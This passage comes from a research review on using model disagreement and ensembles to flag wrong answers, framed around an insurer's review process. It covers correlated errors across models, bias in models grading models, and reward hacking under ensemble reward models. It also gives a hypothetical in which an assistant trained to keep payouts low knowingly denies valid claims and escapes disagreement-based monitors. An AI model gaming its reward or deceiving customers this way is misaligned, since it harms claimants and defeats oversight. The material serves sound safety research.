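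That is a large difference, but the ensemble may have made fewer mistakes rather than ranked them better, because it also produces its answers in a different way. The computation may also differ, even when the share of questions answered is the same. The method runs all five adapters on every partial reply it keeps, which could take less or more computation than 16 ordinary samples, and the adapters have to be trained first.

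Liu and colleagues' noise experiments came closer to an equal budget, with ten replies per question for each method, but the gain on trivia was small. Zhang and colleagues did not include repeated samples from one ordinary adapter in their comparison, and Fonseca and colleagues tested a trained detector, not an ensemble. None of these studies compares Monte Carlo dropout with semantic entropy or stated confidence on written answers.

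The insurer could run a fairer test on its own questions. It would fine-tune five adapters and take one reply from the first as the answer to be judged. It would then draw two sets of ten further replies, one entirely from the first adapter and the other with two replies from each of the five, and compute the semantic entropy of each set using the same grouping method. If ranking answers by the mixed set's entropy put more of the wrong ones among the 1,000 that staff can check, the extra adapters would be worth considering. Asking for a stated confidence with every reply would show whether the mixed set still has an advantage over a signal that takes almost no extra compute.

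## Disagreement between different models and the errors they share

The five adapters in that test would share the same pretraining. Models from different companies have less in common because each company makes its own choices about data, architecture and later training. They are the most varied ensemble the insurer could put together without training anything, so they give an idea of how much variety an internal ensemble lacks.

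### Comparing a model with its peers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, worked with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Their method needs only the text of the replies. A small language model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method compares these lists by cosine similarity. For the model under study, the method then computes three scores:

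within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own replies

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its replies and the other models' replies

uncertainty from the choice of model = total − within-model

Suppose the insurer's model keeps replying that a claim is due within 60 days, while the other models mostly give other deadlines. The first row of the table shows its scores.

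| Similarity among own replies | Similarity to other models | Within-model | Total | Choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Repeated sampling would rate the first reply as safe, but its total uncertainty is high. In the second row, the model's own answers vary, yet the total is the same, because the model's similarity to itself cancels out when the two parts are added, leaving only the average dissimilarity to the other models. In the last row, every model gives the same deadline, so the score is low even if the deadline is wrong.

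The experiment used ten tasks with 100 questions each. It compared ten replies from one model with ten replies from the five models, two from each. A larger model judged correctness against reference answers. The table averages the results over the five models. A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better.

| Task | AUROC, own replies | AUROC, total | Risk-coverage area, own replies | Risk-coverage area, total |
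|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.800 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Translation from German | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.603 | 0.707 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| NQ-open (search-engine questions) | 0.676 | 0.727 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.325 | 0.278 |
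| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.335 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.533 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.220 | 0.195 |

Comparison with other models did better on every task by both measures. The large gains on CoQA and translation are based on very few errors, since each model got three to nine of the 100 questions wrong. The translation AUROCs are averages of the individual models' results, and another table in the paper gives much lower figures for the same task. The HotpotQA results are better evidence because each model made 29 to 42 errors.

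The insurer would gain less than these averages suggest. At its 90% coverage, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 64.9% to 66.9%, but on six of the ten tasks accuracy was no higher than when the model's own variation was used to choose which answers to withhold. Most of the improvement in the risk-coverage area therefore comes from lower coverage, so an office that could check half its replies would benefit more.

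The score for the choice of model, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did badly by itself, with an AUROC of 0.53 on NQ-open and 0.60 on TriviaQA. Both are well below the figures for the model's own variation. Jaeger and colleagues similarly found that, in image classifiers with dropout, disagreement alone ranked errors worse than averaged confidence did. An overseer using this method should rank replies by the total score.

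### Confident errors, larger models and altered copies

Hamidieh and colleagues also pooled the tasks and sorted the answers into three equal groups by within-model uncertainty. The choice-of-model score separated right answers from wrong ones best in the lowest group, where the model's replies barely varied, and it still separated them among the 5% of answers with the least variation. Semantic entropy cannot rank answers on which all samples agree, so a second model adds the most information there. An earlier method consulted a second model only when the first model's replies varied to an intermediate degree, which would miss errors that the first model repeats consistently.

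Part of the contrast between the groups comes from the formula. The choice-of-model score is almost the same as the total when a model's own replies hardly vary, but when they vary a lot, the formula subtracts a large number that is itself a sign of error. The weak separation in the highest group therefore does not mean that the other models' replies added no useful information there.

The method also worked for models stronger than their peers. On TriviaQA, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters against peers of 7 to 9 billion. AUROC tended to fall as the tested model grew, but the total still scored higher than the model's own variation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

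Another test compared separately developed models with a kind of internal ensemble. The researchers replaced the other companies' models with copies of the tested model that had random noise added to the less important directions of their weight matrices. These copies sometimes improved on the model's own variation, but less overall than the separately developed models did. This supports the view that internal ensembles lack useful variety, although adding noise is only one way to build them, and adapters trained on different data might differ more.

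Asking one model more times did not work as well as asking several models. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, 20 replies from one model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while one reply from each of five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because ten-reply ensembles scored up to about 0.1 higher in this comparison than in the main results for the same models and task.

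### Where another model helps least

Different replies do not indicate an error when a question has many acceptable answers. Two good summaries of a news story can emphasise different facts, and there are several ways to correct a misconception. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the choice-of-model score worked best on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions. Across tasks, its AUROC correlated with the overlap between the models' correct answers at 0.72. On such tasks, the models usually give the same answer when they are right and different ones when they are wrong. The insurer's questions about deadlines and limits probably fit this pattern better than a request to explain a policy.

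The other models may also disagree because they are wrong. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, at 69%, and comparing it with the others reduced its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Its choice-of-model score had an AUROC of 0.346, so its correct answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores than its errors. The total beat the model's own variation in more than 40 of the 50 combinations of model and task, and Llama accounted for five of the exceptions.

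A large gap in ability makes false alarms more common. Suppose the insurer's model gets 5 of every 100 replies wrong and a weaker model gets 25 wrong, including three with the same mistake as the insurer's model. The two will disagree on 24 replies, but checking them all will find only two errors by the insurer's model, hardly better than the average of 1.2 from checking 24 replies at random. The tests with larger models show that weaker peers can still help, but the insurer should measure the benefit before paying for them.

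### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurements of shared error. The study used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on 60% of their joint errors. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random picks.

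Random picking is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because question writers include wrong options that look plausible. Two models can both choose such an option without any common training. Whatever the reason they agree, disagreement can't alert the overseer to the error. On HELM, it would reveal only about 40% of the cases in which two models both answer a question wrongly.

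One pair of models in this study resembles an internal ensemble. Kim and colleagues compared a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta built by adding image reading to an earlier text model, with a 70-billion-parameter text model from the same line. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, so disagreement would reveal only 3% of their joint errors. Outsiders cannot always tell whether models share an ancestor. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of their joint errors, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

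Studies of newer models found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

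The number of models matters too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions with up to ten options. All 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of them, but they all chose the same wrong option on only one question, and 36 of them agreed on a wrong option on six others. Complete agreement on an error is therefore rare in a large, mixed group, but an insurer comparing two or three good models has much less protection against shared errors.

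*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can get those problems right. But the models might still give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would then flag the problem for a person to check.

Correlations between pairs cannot predict this joint failure rate. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, each model misses a different question that the other two get right, and all three miss the fourth. In the second, each pair misses a different question together, and all three get the fourth right. Every model misses two questions in both cases, and every pair misses one together, but all three fail on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. A standard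 statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500 predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed rate.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kish's formula, borrowed from survey sampling, converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. With k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

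k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel's value from 2.18 to 1.94 votes. By the same formula, a panel of ten people would be worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

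The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 points. In the study of Colombian law, the best model also beat the majority, with 90.5% against 84.3% for a vote of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions in that study.

These comparisons concern the accuracy of a vote, but an overseer can keep the best model's answers and use the others only to decide what to check. Kohli's figures show that their agreement does carry information:

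| | Items | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| At least one differs | 681 | 251 | 36.9% |

A reviewer who checked only disputed items would find about 90% of the majority's errors, but would have to check 68% of the items. The error rate on unanimous items is hundreds of times higher than it would be if the nine models voted independently. The sample deliberately included many items on which annotators disagreed, so some of the unanimous items are ambiguous even to people, and the error rate might be lower on questions with a settled answer.

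### The trend with capability

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. In the HELM data, after allowing for other factors, when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 5.5 percentage points more often in cases where both were wrong. The increase was only 2.2 points when the models had the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

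κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses each model's probability for every option, which also captures how sure the models are. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with capability on both benchmarks.

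Choosing a model from another developer only modestly reduces the correlation between errors. The last row below comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open models on true and false claims.

| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 |
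| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's panel, the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer made the panel less independent, with 1.93 effective votes, because the best models failed on the same hard items.

### Why the errors coincide

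Shared errors have several plausible causes, and the studies cannot establish how much each contributes. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so a false statement common on the web can enter every model. Distillation from one model to another passes on errors more directly. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to limit this effect, but a developer can also distil from another company's model.

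Shared benchmarks can make models' errors coincide in two ways. Developers who measure progress on the same tests tend to leave the same weaknesses unfixed. Some of a benchmark's official answers may also be wrong, so models that answer those questions correctly all appear to make the same mistake. This would make accurate models' errors look more similar than they are, but it wouldn't harm an overseer.

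Question difficulty may also help explain why models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Better models stop making careless errors on easy questions, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions where a wrong answer is especially plausible. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training may contribute to it. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors differ from those of other models.

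### When one model oversees another

A company might have a second model grade the first one's answers instead of comparing the two models' answers. Errors that the models share then distort the grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to the grader received higher grades, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble good graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

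Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. An insurer that used its second-best model to audit its best one would misjudge both.

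Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In experiments where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two models were less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the errors that two overseers miss together. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

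p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two overseers accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation by 0.10, to 0.26, which is the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs in the table, reduces it only to 8.2%. Making each overseer more accurate can help more. If both error rates fell to 15% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both would accept 6.8% of false claims.

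The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. The researchers read each model's judgement with a probe of its internal activations. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% against 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the insurer would do better to test specific pairs than to choose models by developer. On average, a second model's disagreement exposed about 40% of the better model's errors.

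Part of this shared error can be measured without knowing the right answers. The insurer could ask two models separately whether "the policy covers flooding in the cellar" and "the policy does not cover flooding in the cellar" are true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

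### Cost and learned consensus

Running several models takes more memory or more time than running one, even if they generate no more text in total. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 244 seconds for ten replies from one model and 392 seconds for two replies from each of five models on the same processor, mainly because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors in parallel, the ensemble took about 78 seconds. Since the method uses only text, the insurer could also rent the other models.

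Unequal ability is a harder problem, because a simple average gives a weak model the same weight as a strong one. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to estimate the probability that each model's answer was right. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question. The program's inputs for each answer included its similarity to the other answers, the size of the group that agreed with it, scores for the quality of its reasoning, and the model's stated confidence and past accuracy.

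The best version was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four benchmarks. With 200 questions per benchmark, the gain over the best single model is about 37 questions out of 800. The best version also had a lower (better) Brier score. Agreement in meaning was among the most useful information. The paper also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817, so either some questions were repeated or the description is wrong.

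Other attempts to improve how models are combined gained much less. Kohli tried weighting the nine judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Chen trained programs to choose the best model for each question from the question alone. On a pool of 15 models, perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the best program achieved only about 9% of that gain, and the margin of error for its gain included zero.

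The results may conflict because the methods had different information. Kohli's methods had only the votes and Chen's had only the question, whereas Kallem's program also had each answer's wording, reasoning and confidence. Its three models were small, which left more errors to correct. The program also needed 800 questions with known answers from each benchmark for training and tuning.

Such a program would help an overseer most by assigning a low probability to an answer that all the models agree on but that is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector for this purpose on the internal activations of two models. Among claims that both probes accepted, it ranked the false ones above the true ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset. Using only the better model's activations worked slightly better than using both models', and a more accurate probe for truth reached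 0.90. On datasets it had not been trained on, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.65. Before trusting such a detector on business interruption, the insurer would therefore need checked replies on that subject, including some on which its models agreed.

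## What happens when a model is trained against the disagreement signal

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers measured disagreement after collecting a model's answers, so the score did not influence what the model wrote. Developers can also use the score in training to reward a model for answers that an ensemble rates highly and agrees on. Training then favours any answer that scores well, including those that every member overrates. Suppose one in a thousand of the insurer's draft replies scores well because of an error that all the members share. Such replies hardly affect an AUROC measured on a random sample, but if training keeps rewarding them, they can become the model's usual replies.

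Good results on ordinary answers therefore don't show how well a score will work as a training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises this problem for reward models in general, since a close fit to the training data doesn't guarantee that the score will stay reliable once developers optimise a model to raise it. But *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training can reinforce a flaw only if the model sometimes produces the faulty answer and the judge rewards it.

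### Scoring answers with several reward models

Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which score answers in place of human judges. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, after a person has marked the better answer in each pair. The model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and two points to 88%.

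The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes many small updates. Developers normally add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output moves away from the original model's. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the answers' real quality falls.

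An ensemble of reward models gives each reply several scores, which developers have to combine. They can take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give one reply scores of 4, 4 and 1, and another reply 3, 3 and 3. Both replies have a mean of 3, but the first has a variance of (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 and the second has a variance of zero.

| Rule | Disputed reply (4, 4, 1) | Agreed reply (3, 3, 3) | Choice |
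|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | agreed reply |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2 | 3 | agreed reply |

If the two high scores were 5 instead of 4, the disputed reply would win on the mean but still lose under the other, more cautious rules. Rejecting it is right if the low score is due to a false deadline that the other scores don't reflect. But the low score may be a mistake, in which case the cautious rules reject the better reply.

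Taking the minimum also requires the ensemble members to use a common scale. Training depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same question, so a reward model that added 5 to the score of every answer to one question would fit the data equally well, but its score for that question would rarely be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training term to address this, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

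### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

combined score = −β ln( average of exp(−r / β) ).

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Here are both versions for the disputed reply:

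| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the variance penalty lowers the score to −1, although no member scored the reply below 1. Nothing in the three scores justifies a penalty that strong. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, the typical relative error is about 71%, so the penalty partly reflects chance differences between them.

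### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test these rules against over-optimisation in language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initial weights of their output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question or 3,000 steps of PPO.

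With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final best-of-n result by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to 75% with noisy labels. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, those two methods reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

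The researchers also tracked disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the training target was their mean, but only about 20% when the target included a variance penalty. Rising disagreement was therefore a useful warning while training ignored it, but disagreement stayed low once training penalised it. Evaluation by the larger judge confirmed that the answers had improved, so low disagreement was mostly a good sign here, but the researchers could not have established that from the disagreement alone.

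Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were nearly equally accurate on familiar pairs but often chose different answers. When two of the largest picked the best of 16 summaries of a forum post, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy and 40% if they came from different copies.

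They then compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. They picked the best of 64 summaries by reward score, averaging the scores within each ensemble. The chosen summary beat the unoptimised model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pretraining ensemble. The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the average score that a larger reward model assigned to an assistant's replies after the assistant was trained against the smallest reward models.

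| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble differing in fine-tuning | Ensemble differing in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened and the model could optimize the score more freely, quality collapsed with the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble but fell much less with the pretraining ensemble. An ensemble of adapters resembles the fine-tuning ensemble because its members all share one pretrained model.

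These gains came mostly from averaging. The rule for combining scores made little difference in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, and the mean usually did best or close to it. In the bottom right cell of the table, subtracting the standard deviation of the scores would have lowered the result from 1.22 to 0.64. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for summaries scored by the smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues' clearest evidence for cautious rules also came from a small reward model with noisy labels, so penalising disagreement may help mainly when each member is unreliable. Neither study supports the idea that an ensemble that resists over-optimisation must have a good disagreement signal.

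### Errors that the whole ensemble rewarded

Even the pretraining ensembles did not correct some errors. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries. When the model was rewarded for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. If the insurer rewarded its assistant for avoiding factual errors, the assistant could similarly learn to leave out deadlines to avoid stating them incorrectly.

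Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the members' training data. The members learn from preference pairs to distinguish between ordinary answers of similar quality, but training then moves the model towards answers unlike any in those pairs. On those answers, all the members may extend the same slight preference too far and so agree with each other. Eisenstein and colleagues expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

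The choice of judge probably explains part of the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. In their study, the same large reward model labelled the data and measured success, so any output it wrongly favoured would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data. Its ratings showed more over-optimisation than those of the judge trained on that data.

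### Why adding members does not remove a shared error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the result of training against it approaches that of training against the true reward, except for the effect of any bias its members share.

Their analysis also shows how training can amplify a small error that all ensemble members share. With a KL penalty of strength λ, training to the optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If every member overrates an answer by one point, the odds of the model choosing it over an equally good answer that they rate correctly rise by a factor of exp(1 / λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.25.

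*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relates how far a chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality to the number of answers searched. Suppose each scorer's error is a shared part with variance 0.5 plus an independent part with variance 1. With five scorers, the error of their mean has variance 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7. If the highest-scoring of K answers is chosen, its score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2 × 0.7 × ln K) on average, provided extreme errors are rare enough. This bound is 2.2 points for 32 answers and 3.1 for 1,000. Adding scorers without limit lowers the bound for 32 answers only to 1.9. Removing the shared part would lower it to 1.2 with just five scorers, but would leave their expected disagreement unchanged.

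They also tested five scorers on mathematics problems, choosing among 32 answers from a very small language model. Panels of five overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single scorers did and chose slightly better answers. On 120 test problems, taking the panel's mean score led to a correct answer 12 times, using the minimum score or a disagreement penalty 13 times each, and using the best single scorer 9 times. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than the mean. The small model was right only 3% of the time, so this test had little power to distinguish between these methods.

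### Attempts to make the signal last

Researchers have also looked for ensembles that need less compute than pretraining several models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared model, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a distribution around a single adapter. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains five adapters together with an extra term that pushes their weight matrices in different directions. With Llama-2-7B, this ensemble reached 72.0% accuracy on preference pairs, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model.

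The extra term also changed how disagreement behaved under optimisation. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply early in training, when answers were still improving, and then hardly distinguished good answers from over-optimised ones. With the diverse adapters, it rose gradually. Training a summarising model against the diverse adapters' mean still led to marked over-optimisation, but subtracting their standard deviation from the mean eliminated it in an experiment with four random seeds. However, the same reward model labelled the data and measured success, as in Coste and colleagues' study. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too large for good answers that are only slightly unusual.

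Another approach repairs the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for answers that one reward model rates highly but on which reward models disagree strongly. It adds about 1,000 of these to the training data as examples of bad answers and retrains the model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds. This is a good use of disagreement because it corrects the errors that disagreement reveals. But a search guided by disagreement is unlikely to find answers that all the reward models overrate, so these may remain even when the search finds nothing.

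Ensemble members may all make the same mistake on unfamiliar answers, so *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead keeps the model close to behaviour that the data support. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still subtracts a penalty, but replaces disagreement with an estimate of how unfamiliar an answer is. This estimate could catch the lists and the overlong summaries, on which the members agreed, but it may also penalise a correct reply to an unusual question.

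Language models that grade answers directly can be exploited in the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one such judge learned to produce answers that other strong judges also overrated. The paper suggests ensembles of judges as one remedy, but its result shows that the judges in an ensemble may share the same weakness.

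### Keeping the warning separate from the target

These experiments optimise against reward models' scores, not the uncertainty scores an overseer would use to check factual replies, so they suggest only that disagreement may become less informative once a model has learned to keep it low. An insurer that trains its assistant with a disagreement penalty should not rely on the same scorers to decide which replies staff check. Best-of-n sampling also led to over-optimisation, even though it does not change the model's weights, so an office that drafts 64 replies and sends the one with the least disagreement runs a similar risk.

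A separate ensemble gives a better reading. When one of Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 when scored by reward models that shared its pretraining. They averaged 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining, so about three quarters of the apparent gain remained. Even models with different pretraining could share errors with the model that chose the summaries. Staff would also need to check a random sample of replies after training, because a threshold set on the old replies may no longer suit the new ones.

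Disagreement also measures ignorance rather than intent, because it rises when the members' training has left an answer unsettled. Suppose the insurer had rewarded its assistant for keeping payouts low, and the assistant had learned to tell customers that valid claims are not covered, even though its internal computation identifies the right clause. The assistant would not be uncertain about the policy, and dropout passes or adapters built on it would probably give the same false reply, so their disagreement would be as low as on a question it answers correctly. A separately trained model might contradict it, but the conflict would look the same as one caused by an honest mistake.

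Afrin and Shihab prove that reward scores alone cannot reveal an error that every scorer shares. Finding such an error requires further assumptions or evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a check of the reply against the policy.

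## Studies of abstention, deferral and human review

An overseer has to use an uncertainty score to decide whether the system should send each reply, abstain by withholding it, or defer by passing the question to a stronger model or a person. The standard rule for this choice goes back to Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition systems, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Under this rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from predicting is higher than the loss from abstaining, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains.

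### The cost of an error and the cost of a check

If a wrong reply costs the insurer £100 and a check costs £5, staff should check any reply whose probability p of being wrong is above 5%, meaning confidence is below 95%. This assumes that a check always corrects the error. If staff recognise only 80% of the errors they look at, a check saves £80 × p on average, so it is worth its £5 cost only when p is above 6.25%.

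Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many inputs the system rejects at each threshold. Suppose that raising the permitted error probability from 5% to 6% lets through another 400 replies. Each has a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong, so about 22 of them should be wrong. Adding up the expected errors at each step gives the total without anyone checking a reply. Like the match between disagreement and error rates, this works only if the probabilities are correct.

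Miscalibrated scores make the rule expensive. A reply scored at 96% passes the 95% threshold, but if such replies are right only 85% of the time, sending one costs £15 on average, three times the price of a check. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. The insurer could set a higher threshold for business interruption than for burst pipes, but it would need checked replies on both subjects to choose the thresholds.

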